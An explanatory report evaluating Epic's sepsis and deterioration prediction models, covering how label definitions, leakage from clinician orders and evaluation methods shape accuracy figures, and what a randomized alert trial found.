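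SIRS gave early warning twice as often as Epic's model, but it also flagged more than half of the patients without sepsis, so it was bound to catch many septic patients early. SIRS also had an unfair advantage because four of the five hospitals ran live SIRS alerts in their emergency departments, and some doctors may have ordered cultures in response. Epic had claimed that its model identified more septic patients in time than SIRS while raising fewer alerts. In North Carolina, the model did raise fewer alerts, but by this measure it identified fewer septic patients in time.

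qSOFA makes a better comparison because it flagged a similar share of patients. Epic's model had slightly fewer false alarms and slightly higher sensitivity over the whole stay, and qSOFA was slightly more likely to give early warning. That is a poor return for a complex proprietary model, when three observations at the bedside do nearly as well.

### Deterioration scores

The Deterioration Index fell short by much less than the sepsis model. Its pooled AUROC was 0.01 below Epic's figure, while the sepsis model's was 0.11 below the bottom of Epic's range. The index's AUROC still ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at a hospital in the Yale New Haven system.

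Many hospitals used Epic's Deterioration Index in the first months of the pandemic, although Epic had developed it before COVID-19 and nobody had independently evaluated it. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 392 COVID-19 admissions from March to May 2020 and found an AUROC of 0.79. Of the patients who reached a score of 68.8, 74% later needed intensive care or a ventilator or died, and they typically reached that score 24 hours before deteriorating. A score that high gave doctors good reason to act, but 61% of the patients who deteriorated did not reach it beforehand, so a lower score did not mean that a patient was safe.

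Byrd and colleagues tested the index on a general mix of patients at eight hospitals in the University of Minnesota's health system, where it was running silently. Using the highest score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.685, much lower than the 0.801 Epic had reported. Using every score, they found 0.759, somewhat higher than the 0.710 Epic reported after it switched to that method in late 2022. Epic said the new method better reflects what clinicians experience.

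Patel and colleagues left the Minnesota study out of their average, and the studies they included used a mixture of these methods, so the close match between 0.79 and 0.80 may be partly luck. It is still fair to say that the index's shortfall was smaller overall, since most individual results lie between 0.77 and 0.85.

In Minnesota, a threshold of 68.3 gave a positive predictive value of only 10%, although Singh and colleagues had found 74% at almost the same threshold. The values differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted COVID-19 patients who deteriorated at any point in their stay, while the Minnesota team counted scores that were followed by deterioration within 12 hours. A quarter of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, but only 0.7% of the Minnesota scores were followed by deterioration in that time. Lowering the Minnesota threshold to 37.4 would have caught half of the deteriorations,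 but staff would have had to check 48 high scores to find each correct one.

Byrd and colleagues found that sensitivity was about a third lower for American Indian and Alaska Native patients than for White patients. However, only 33 American Indian and Alaska Native patients deteriorated, and the researchers caution that the hospitals might have been quicker to send White patients to intensive care. They also reviewed the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and classified 43 of the cases by preventability. They judged 39 of those 43 unlikely or clearly impossible to prevent, so even a perfect warning might have done little for most of these patients.

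A model that matches its vendor's figure may still be a poor choice. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using 362,926 admissions to seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The last two columns of the table use medium-risk thresholds, which the researchers chose to give the scores similar sensitivity.

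| Score | AUROC | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (machine learning) | 0.895 | 20% | 84% |
| NEWS2 (simple points score) | 0.831 | 30% | 82% |
| NEWS (simple points score) | 0.829 | 32% | 84% |
| Rothman Index (proprietary) | 0.828 | 21% | 71% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 33% | 82% |
| MEWS (simple points score) | 0.757 | 36% | 83% |

Epic's index reached the AUROC that Epic had reported but performed worse than NEWS, Britain's openly published National Early Warning Score. NEWS flagged slightly fewer patients and identified slightly more of those who deteriorated. The differences are small, but one would expect a proprietary model with far more data to outperform NEWS.

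The index looked worse at a high-risk threshold, where its median lead time was one hour, compared with eight for NEWS. The one-hour median mostly reflects how many patients the index missed, because the researchers gave every missed case a lead time of zero. At this threshold, the index missed 46% of the patients who deteriorated, compared with 33% for NEWS. It also flagged fewer patients.

Four of the nine researchers, including Edelson, also helped develop the winning score, eCARTv5, according to the author list of *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025). Its first-place result needs confirmation from people who did not build it. This problem affects the comparison between NEWS and Epic's index less, because the team developed neither.

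The Yale New Haven results also support the explanation for the sepsis model's uneven accuracy. All six scores did best at the hospital where the fewest patients went to intensive care. Five of the six did worst at the hospital with the oldest patients and the highest rates of intensive care transfer and death. The accuracy of Epic's index fell to 0.727 there, and even eCARTv5 lost some accuracy. This shared pattern suggests that the variation did not come from a weakness peculiar to Epic's model.

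### Sepsis models from other developers

Vendors' figures can also be too optimistic for pediatric models. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments of a large pediatric health system from 2021 to 2024. The researchers' definition of accuracy accounted for the threshold in use and when the alert reached the nurse. By that definition, the model did worse than its vendor had reported, which the researchers attributed to differences in workflow, record-keeping and patients.

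Sepsis is so rare in children's emergency departments that even a good model would produce mostly false alerts. After the alerts went live, only 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. At that rate, a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a PPV of about 2%.

Care sped up once the alerts were on. Septic children received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the change in antibiotics was borderline statistically significant. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, which could easily be chance. The researchers compared one period with a later one, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. An alert also led staff to gather for a "sepsis huddle", which may explain some of the improvement.

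A model can stay accurate in a new health system. Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, developed a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Even the lowest value was far higher than any that version 1 of Epic's model achieved in the nine-hospital network.

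Some of that lead may come from the setting, because emergency departments see everyone from people with sprained ankles to people in septic shock, and such varied patients are easier to rank than a ward full of sick ones. Researchers from Duke also took part in the test, which makes it less independent than the Michigan study of Epic's model. Despite the high AUROC, the PPV at the four sites, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was between 18% and 25%, so at a typical threshold most of the patients flagged by Sepsis Watch would not have had sepsis.

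## Why did the developer and the hospitals measure such different accuracy?

Epic measured an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and Michigan measured 0.63, for the same formula with the same weights. Differences between hospitals' patients explain part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from decisions that both sides had to make before calculating an AUROC: which patients had sepsis and when it began, which of a patient's scores to count, and whether to evaluate the model once per stay or once per score. When researchers changed just one of these decisions, the AUROC of an unchanged model sometimes barely moved and sometimes fell by as much as 0.40.

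### Labels from billing codes

Epic took the labels for version 1 from billing codes, the diagnoses a hospital lists when it bills an insurer. Staff finalize these codes after the patient has gone home, and billing practices differ between services and hospitals, as Singh pointed out in the University of Michigan's 2021 release. Two patients with the same illness can therefore get different labels. Training on these labels fits the model partly to sepsis and partly to the billing habits of three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

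A billing code also records only that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, not when. A model meant to give early warning needs a specific time to predict, so Epic used the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh explained that this taught the model to find the cases doctors had noticed, at the time they noticed them.

Under Epic's labeling rule, a model scores higher when it agrees with the doctors and lower when it flags a patient they missed. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon and her doctors notice at five. The rule dates her sepsis to five, so an alert at four counts as an early warning. If her doctors never notice and nobody bills for sepsis, she counts as a patient without it, and an alert at noon counts as a false alarm.

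(Ostermayer and colleagues give a different account, in which Epic classified patients by their lactate values. The Colorado paper they cite for this doesn't mention it. Since a lactate order often reflects a suspicion of sepsis, both accounts may describe the same rule.)

Studies that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes got results closer to Epic's. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list an AUROC of 0.83 for the Prisma Health study, the top of Epic's range. In Colorado, Bennett and colleagues found 0.73. The use of codes may not be the only reason for the closer results, though. The Colorado researchers had no onset time to use as a cutoff, so they used scores from the whole stay, including any that the model produced after treatment had begun.

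### One model, three clinical definitions

Most later researchers replaced billing codes with rules that a computer can apply to clinical records. Three such rules are common in the United States, each with a different purpose.

Researchers and model developers usually use Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition from 2016. It requires a two-point rise in the SOFA score for organ failure and a suspected infection, which in practice means that a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues note that its creators wanted to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, which is different from establishing who has sepsis.

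Hospitals must report the quality of their sepsis care using Medicare's SEP-1 measure, which uses the older SIRS signs plus organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed to count cases across the country, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction, which makes it stricter about infection than Sepsis-3.

Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same set of scores. They ran version 2 silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, from March to August 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters from the same system, using Sepsis-3 labels. The test covered 198,494 encounters, two-thirds of them emergency visits that ended without admission.

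| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that set the onset time | Culture or antibiotics | SIRS signs with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
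| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its PPV is highest under Sepsis-3. The PPV is higher mainly because Sepsis-3 classes more than twice as many patients as septic, so any given alert is more likely to be correct. Dividing each PPV by the share of encounters with sepsis removes most of that advantage. The resulting ratio shows how much more likely sepsis is after an alert than in encounters overall. It is about 5.7 under SEP-1, 3.9 under Sepsis-3 and 3.0 under the Adult Sepsis Event, which ranks the definitions in the same order as the AUROC does.

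Surprisingly, the model did better on SEP-1 than on the definition used to train it. One likely reason is that SEP-1's criteria include abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which are also among the model's inputs. Another is that the typical SEP-1 case began almost six hours after arrival, when the record already held plenty of data, while the typical Adult Sepsis Event began less than two hours after arrival.

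The definitions also select patients with different severity of illness. In-hospital mortality was 22% under SEP-1 and 19% under the Adult Sepsis Event. It was lower under Sepsis-3, but the paper's figures don't match, since it reports 14% and its count of deaths works out to 9%.

Researchers who use the same definition of sepsis may still date its onset differently. The 70-year-old woman's score rose from 3 at ten o'clock to 6 at noon. Suppose her doctor ordered blood cultures at 11:15 and antibiotics at 11:30, and a blood test at 12:30 showed that her kidneys were failing. Dutta and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3 puts the onset at 11:15, so an alert at noon is 45 minutes late. Ostermayer and colleagues also used Sepsis-3 but dated the onset to the rise in the SOFA score, which puts it at 12:30 and makes the same alert 30 minutes early.

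Two other teams adapted Sepsis-3 further but still called the result Sepsis-3. Tuttle and colleagues replaced the SOFA score with the three bedside signs of qSOFA. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) had no culture results in its Berlin data, so it used three days of antibiotics as evidence of infection.

Version 2's AUROC varied by 0.09 depending on the clinical definition used. The gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures for version 1 was 0.13 to 0.20, so a definitional effect of 0.09 would probably not explain all of it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the 0.09 comes from a different model and Dutta and colleagues did not test billing codes.

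### Orders that reveal a doctor's suspicion

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs already contain the answer, or someone's guess at it. In the crudest cases, the inputs include information that would not yet exist when the model has to make its prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict events during a hospital stay from that stay's diagnosis codes, which hospitals assign only after the patient has left. Some of the models that predicted death in hospital could use a code for brain death.

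A subtler problem is that version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model uses medication orders as inputs. These orders are available in real time, so the software can use them at the bedside. But a doctor who orders antibiotics has usually already decided that the patient may have a serious infection. The order then raises the score and triggers an alert to consider sepsis. The model is counted as having identified a septic patient, even though the alert gave the doctor no new information.

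Nearly every patient with recognized sepsis receives antibiotics and most other patients don't, so an antibiotic order strongly predicts the sepsis label. A model trained only to fit past records will therefore give it a large weight, whether or not the order comes early enough to be useful.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis by a combination of the CDC and Medicare criteria. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture in each stay as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times from the highest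 score in each stay, each time changing the point after which they ignored a septic patient's scores.

| Scores counted for septic patients | AUROC | Sensitivity at a score of 6 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts sepsis. The 0.62 matches the 0.63 from Michigan's 2021 study, which also counted scores up to the onset of sepsis. The university's 2021 release implied a stricter cutoff, at the moment a clinician intervened, which would have produced a lower figure. Kamran and colleagues found that the model ranked patients no better than chance before any sign of treatment.

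These cutoffs differ so much because doctors tend to act before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, a clinician had placed at least one of the four orders before that point. The lactate test came first in nearly half of the stays. American hospitals have a reason to act early, since SEP-1 grades them on prompt treatment.

Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the values in the first two rows of the table. Counting some scores from after doctors recognized sepsis would produce a range like this, but whether Epic did so is a guess, because Kamran and colleagues did not examine the company's evaluation.

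When the researchers used only scores from before the blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53. With only scores from before the fluid order, it was 0.61, almost as high as with no such restriction. Doctors give fluids for many reasons, such as dehydration or low blood pressure after surgery, but they mostly order blood cultures when they suspect a dangerous infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

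A competing explanation is that stopping the count earlier also leaves the model with less information, and any model will do worse when the hospital knows little about a patient. The typical septic patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues checked this by dividing septic patients into five groups according to how many orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, so thin records cannot fully explain the gap. But the gap shrank as the number of orders grew, so thin records explain part of it.

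They also built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model's drop was due entirely to early, sparse data, then more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened without any leakage. The true share may be smaller, because nurses' assessments can also reflect a suspicion of sepsis, which would mean the comparison model had some leakage too.

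Kamran and colleagues concluded that leakage and scarce data both contributed, and their evidence supports that better than the simpler explanation, popular in headlines, that the software was copying the doctors. How much each contributed hardly matters to a hospital that bought the model to find patients before staff did, because the scores were uninformative at that stage either way.

Leakage also makes it harder to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, as Epic had recommended for physicians and nurses. The score needs more evidence to reach a higher threshold, and some of that evidence is the doctors' own orders. EHRIntelligence reports that in the North Carolina study, clinicians had acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached thresholds from 8 to 10.

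Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test on version 2. Under Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the orders for cultures or antibiotics. This follows almost automatically from the two definitions. Both place the onset of sepsis at a culture or antibiotics unless organ dysfunction comes sooner, so nearly all scores from before the onset are also from before those orders. Lactate orders are a more informative cutoff because they play no part in the definitions. With only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

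Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the PPV, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, rose from 24% to 38% in the same test, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were in the comparison. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 at four other health systems and found that its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when they counted only scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion.

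### One mark per stay or one per score

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes can be right about the stay as a whole even when most of its individual scores are wrong. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated version 2 by whole stay (encounter level) and by individual score (prediction level) on the same 31,951 hospitalizations around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 at the encounter level and 0.62 at the prediction level. The PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for every correct one from six to 24.

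The encounter-level result used one score for each stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For all other patients, it was the highest score in the entire stay.

For the prediction-level result, every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, then averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

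The encounter-level method depends on hindsight, because only someone who knows when sepsis began can pick out the eight hours before it. A patient's score might reach 40 on Monday for no good reason, and the patient might then develop sepsis on Thursday with a score of 30. The method would keep Thursday's 30 and discard Monday's false alarm, but the nurse would have had to respond to both.

Length of stay also affects measured accuracy. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, patients with sepsis stayed a median of 6.8 days, while those without it stayed 4.7 hours, since many were emergency visitors who soon went home. Most patients without sepsis therefore left before they had much chance to set off a false alarm.

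The chance of a false alarm grows quickly as a patient is scored repeatedly. Suppose that each score of a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* scores is then 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 18% after 20 scores (five hours) and 95% after 300 scores (just over three days). The model would therefore wrongly flag almost every patient without sepsis who stayed that long, even if it was right about 99% of the individual scores.

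Real scores are not independent, since two scores taken 15 minutes apart share nearly all their inputs. A patient who sets off one false alarm will probably set off another soon afterward. The false alarms are therefore concentrated in fewer patients, and the share of patients with at least one is lower than the formula gives. The total does not change, so 300 scores with a 1% false-alarm rate still produce three false alarms on average.

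The number of scores per patient varies a lot between hospitals. Wong and colleagues report a median of 11 at MetroHealth and 93 at Michigan. If each score had the same 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of patients with 11 scores would have at least one, compared with 61% of those with 93. The encounter-level AUROC was indeed higher at MetroHealth (0.92) than at Michigan (0.82), although Michigan's patients were also sicker and harder to tell apart.

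Tuttle and colleagues then simulated staff muting repeat alerts by silencing the model for a patient for eight hours after each alert. The AUROC dropped to 0.53. They explain that patients who eventually develop sepsis often have early false alarms, and silencing the model after those can suppress a later, correct alert.

That figure probably understates the value of the alerts to staff. If sepsis begins ten hours after an alert, this method records a false alarm and then a missed case. But a nurse who examined the patient after the alert may have watched her more closely from then on.

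Other prediction-level results for version 2 were well above 0.62. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour window. Both used versions trained on local data, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general one. The averaging probably matters too. In the Boston data, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores were also most likely to reach the threshold in the first two hours. Pooling all scores raises the measured accuracy because of this overlap in timing. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour removes that effect.

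Tuttle and colleagues say that neither method fully solves the problem. The encounter-level figure relies on hindsight and combines time spans that don't match. The prediction-level figure depends on which windows are chosen and is hard to translate into terms a clinician would recognize. The encounter-level figure may matter more to a hospital deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list for the whole stay, while a nurse who has to answer every pop-up will care more about the prediction-level figure.

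Encounter-level evaluation can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Do and colleagues tested a sepsis model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin and found about the same AUROC, 0.67, whether they counted every hourly score or only each patient's highest. When they matched patients so that those with and without sepsis had similar observation times, the AUROC based on the highest scores rose by 0.08. Without matching, the patients who never developed sepsis had more hours in which to reach a high score by chance, which lowered the AUROC. Encounter-level evaluation can therefore overstate or understate accuracy, depending on which group the researchers observe for longer.

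The same bias affects Kamran and colleagues' results. Their septic patients met the criteria for sepsis a median of five hours into the stay, while the patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. The published sensitivities and PPVs imply that roughly a fifth of the patients without sepsis reached a score of 6 in all three tests. The researchers therefore seem to have counted those patients' scores over the whole stay in every test, even when they shortened the period for the septic patients. In the test that gave 0.87, the septic patients had the longer period, because they stayed a median of 268 hours.

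So part of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 reflects how long each group had to reach a high score. This difference in time may also explain why 0.47 is slightly below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that the model ranked patients backward. It does not explain the early alerts' sensitivity of 20%, which depends only on the septic patients. Four out of five of them had not reached the threshold when a clinician first acted.

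### Errors and defensible choices

Epic's clearest mistake was using antibiotic orders as inputs to a model it offered as an early warning. An order appears when the clinician acts, so it is close to useless for that purpose, though it would be fine for counting septic patients at the end of the month. It also makes the model look better in any test that does not exclude it.

The labels were also a mistake. Researchers already knew that billing codes didn't reliably identify patients with sepsis, and Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, had been available for two years when Epic released version 1. Dating the onset to the clinician's intervention made the labels worse, because the model then counted as successful if it kept up with the doctors. Epic evidently came to prefer a clinical definition, since it built version 2 on Sepsis-3.

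The hospitals' labels are better, but they have a milder form of the same defect. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that Sepsis-3 includes only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis was never treated counts as healthy, just as under Epic's original rule. The automated labels in these studies can't be used to measure how many such patients a model would have caught, although an alert could help these patients most.

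Other differences reflect reasonable choices. A hospital worried about its Medicare quality scores should test a model against SEP-1, while a researcher comparing models across countries would do better with Sepsis-3. Both choices are legitimate, even if the resulting AUROCs differ by 0.05. Reporting one result per stay is also legitimate, and it cannot explain Michigan's low figure, because the Michigan researchers did it too.

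Epic's comparison with the SIRS checklist belongs in this group. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), published a week after the Michigan study, two of its clinicians wrote that they had wanted a tool that did the same job as SIRS with fewer false alarms. If both tools are tested on the same patients with the same labels, even imperfect labels can show which one screens better.

The same article said that customers could read the details of the model's development and use a "validation utility" to measure its accuracy on their own patients. The reliability of that measurement depends on the label and cutoff used. A hospital that tested version 1 against its own billing codes, using scores from the entire stay, could easily have gotten a figure close to Epic's and concluded that the model worked.

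## Did the revised model work better, and do such alerts help patients?

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranks patients by risk clearly better than version 1, and this time the independent results agree with Epic's own. But most of version 2's alerts are still false. The published tests of version 2 measured only its accuracy, so the evidence on whether sepsis alerts help patients comes from version 1 and other systems. Little of that evidence comes from randomized trials.

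### What Epic changed

Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. EHRIntelligence describes the update as a response to critical evaluations, but the Michigan study did not appear until June 2021, so that study can't have prompted the work.

Version 2 uses a tree model, in which the effect of one input can depend on another. A fast heart rate can add more to a patient's total when blood pressure is also falling, whereas in version 1's regression it adds the same amount for every patient. Epic also trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, so the model predicts an event that can be dated from clinical records.

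It is less clear whether a dose of antibiotics can still raise the score in version 2. Wong and colleagues say that using antibiotics as an input probably contributed to version 1's poor results, and that version 2 addressed earlier methodological concerns. But Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among version 2's inputs. Both statements can be true, since those medications may not include antibiotics. The accuracy results are more informative. When researchers counted only scores from before any sign of treatment, version 1 did no better than chance. Version 2 lost at most 0.03 of its AUROC in a similar test, and a model that relied heavily on antibiotic orders would have lost much more.

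The biggest practical change is local training. Epic specifies the model's structure, inputs and training settings, and each hospital matches the inputs to its own records and trains the model on its own past patients. If one hospital orders a lactate test for nearly everyone with a fever and another reserves it for the very ill, the test can carry different weight in each hospital's model. A good result at one hospital shows that Epic's method can work, but other hospitals still have to check their own models because each was trained on different data.

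### The test at four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters, of which 7,401 (3.3%) involved sepsis. Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had both worked on the 2021 Michigan study, so the team was unlikely to favor Epic. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one academic hospital, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. All four health systems had trained version 2 on their own past patients before switching it on.

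For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 caught 60% of septic patients, then compared the other measures at that point.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
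| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Evaluations per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead time before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, a PPV of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. For each septic patient it caught, version 1 flagged 6 to 13 patients who did not have sepsis, compared with 3 to 7 for version 2.

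Michigan's AUROC is just below Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86, Oregon's is within it, and the other two are above it. The results agree with Epic's partly because Epic and the outside researchers now used the same definition of sepsis. It probably also helped that each hospital tested a model already trained on its own records.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from Michigan in 2021. Even version 1 reached 0.84 at one of the four systems, well above its best result in the nine-hospital network. The new test included emergency visits, which make ranking patients easier, and half the encounters at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

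Comparing the two versions on the same patients avoids that problem, but it still favored version 2 in some ways. Version 2 had trained on data from the same hospitals, while version 1 kept its old weights. The researchers scored both models against the Sepsis-3 definition, which only version 2 had learned to predict. Version 2's alerts were also live, so they could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made a patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was about as common as before the switch. That is reassuring, but version 1's alerts were live before the switch and could have had the same effect.

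None of the four systems ran version 2 without local training, so the study can't separate the benefit of the new design from that of training. Tuttle and colleagues found that the general version had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay in Boston, which suggests that the design accounts for a good part of the benefit.

A hospital that copies another's alert threshold may get different results, as the table shows. At Michigan, the threshold had to be as low as 14 to catch 60% of septic patients, so Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have caught fewer. At the other three systems, 25 would have caught more than 60%, but with more false alarms than a threshold set to catch 60%.

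Even at its best, version 2 creates a lot of work. The Michigan figures imply about 50 flagged patients a day, of whom about seven had sepsis or would develop it. If staff responded to every high score, they would need 21 to 35 evaluations to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next 12 hours. In a simulation, muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct stayed low.

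An alert can also come too early to be useful. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A nurse who went to the bedside that early would probably have found nothing to treat. Emory's median lead time was shorter, at 1.9 hours, but an alert that close to sepsis is more likely to reflect a detectable infection.

The model did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. At Emory, 72% of cases started there, compared with 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long and complicated stay. After accounting for each group's rate of sepsis, they found no sign that the model worked unusually badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group.

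### The first hour

The accuracy figures leave out some patients who were already very ill when they arrived. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores during the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, a routine test that includes white blood cells. Scores without that result varied too much in Epic's own tests. Wong and colleagues followed the advice, so they had no usable score for patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, and had to exclude them all.

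The exclusion removed 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. If those patients counted as missed cases, a sensitivity of 60% would fall to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

That calculation somewhat understates the model's performance. Because Sepsis-3 depends on a culture and antibiotics, someone had usually already recognized the danger, and no early warning could have come much sooner. But hospitals with slow laboratories should expect a longer blind spot, and it comes at the start of the visit, when a busy emergency department has the least information about a patient.

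An earlier, smaller test gave similar results. Danielle Currey and Yasir Tarabichi, who both later worked on the four-system study, tested version 2 in 2025 on 35,076 emergency encounters at a safety-net hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1, according to Dutta and colleagues. Such models do best in emergency departments, so the 0.90 is weak evidence of how well version 2 works on the wards.

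### A randomized trial of version 1

Version 1 had poor results in Michigan but did well in a randomized trial in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which ran in MetroHealth's main emergency department from August to December 2019.

The hospital first ran the model silently for nine months. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a presentation to other Ohio hospitals, Tarabichi (2021) reports a sensitivity of 89.5%, a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27% at a threshold of 5. This was an easier test than Michigan's because it included only patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, and measured how well the score picked out those who would die or spend three days in intensive care. More usefully, the score reached 5 before the first antibiotics in 53.6% of cases, when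 an alert could still speed up treatment.

Before the trial, the hospital standardized its response to sepsis for all patients and trained its staff. The software then sorted patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID numbers. If a patient in the first group reached the threshold, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist received a message. For the second group, the software recorded the alert but did not show it to anyone.

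According to Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, the pharmacist then read the patient's chart and talked to the clinician in charge. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist sped up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
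| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Median length of stay | 3.2 days | 4.0 days | 0.12 |
| Died in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) | 0.086 |
| Died within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |
| Returned within 28 days | 70 (24.6%) | 96 (30.7%) | 0.096 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alerts had no effect. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the alerts sped up antibiotics and gave patients more days at home. The difference in deaths also favored the alerts, as did every other row in the table, but it could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to show whether the alerts reduce deaths.

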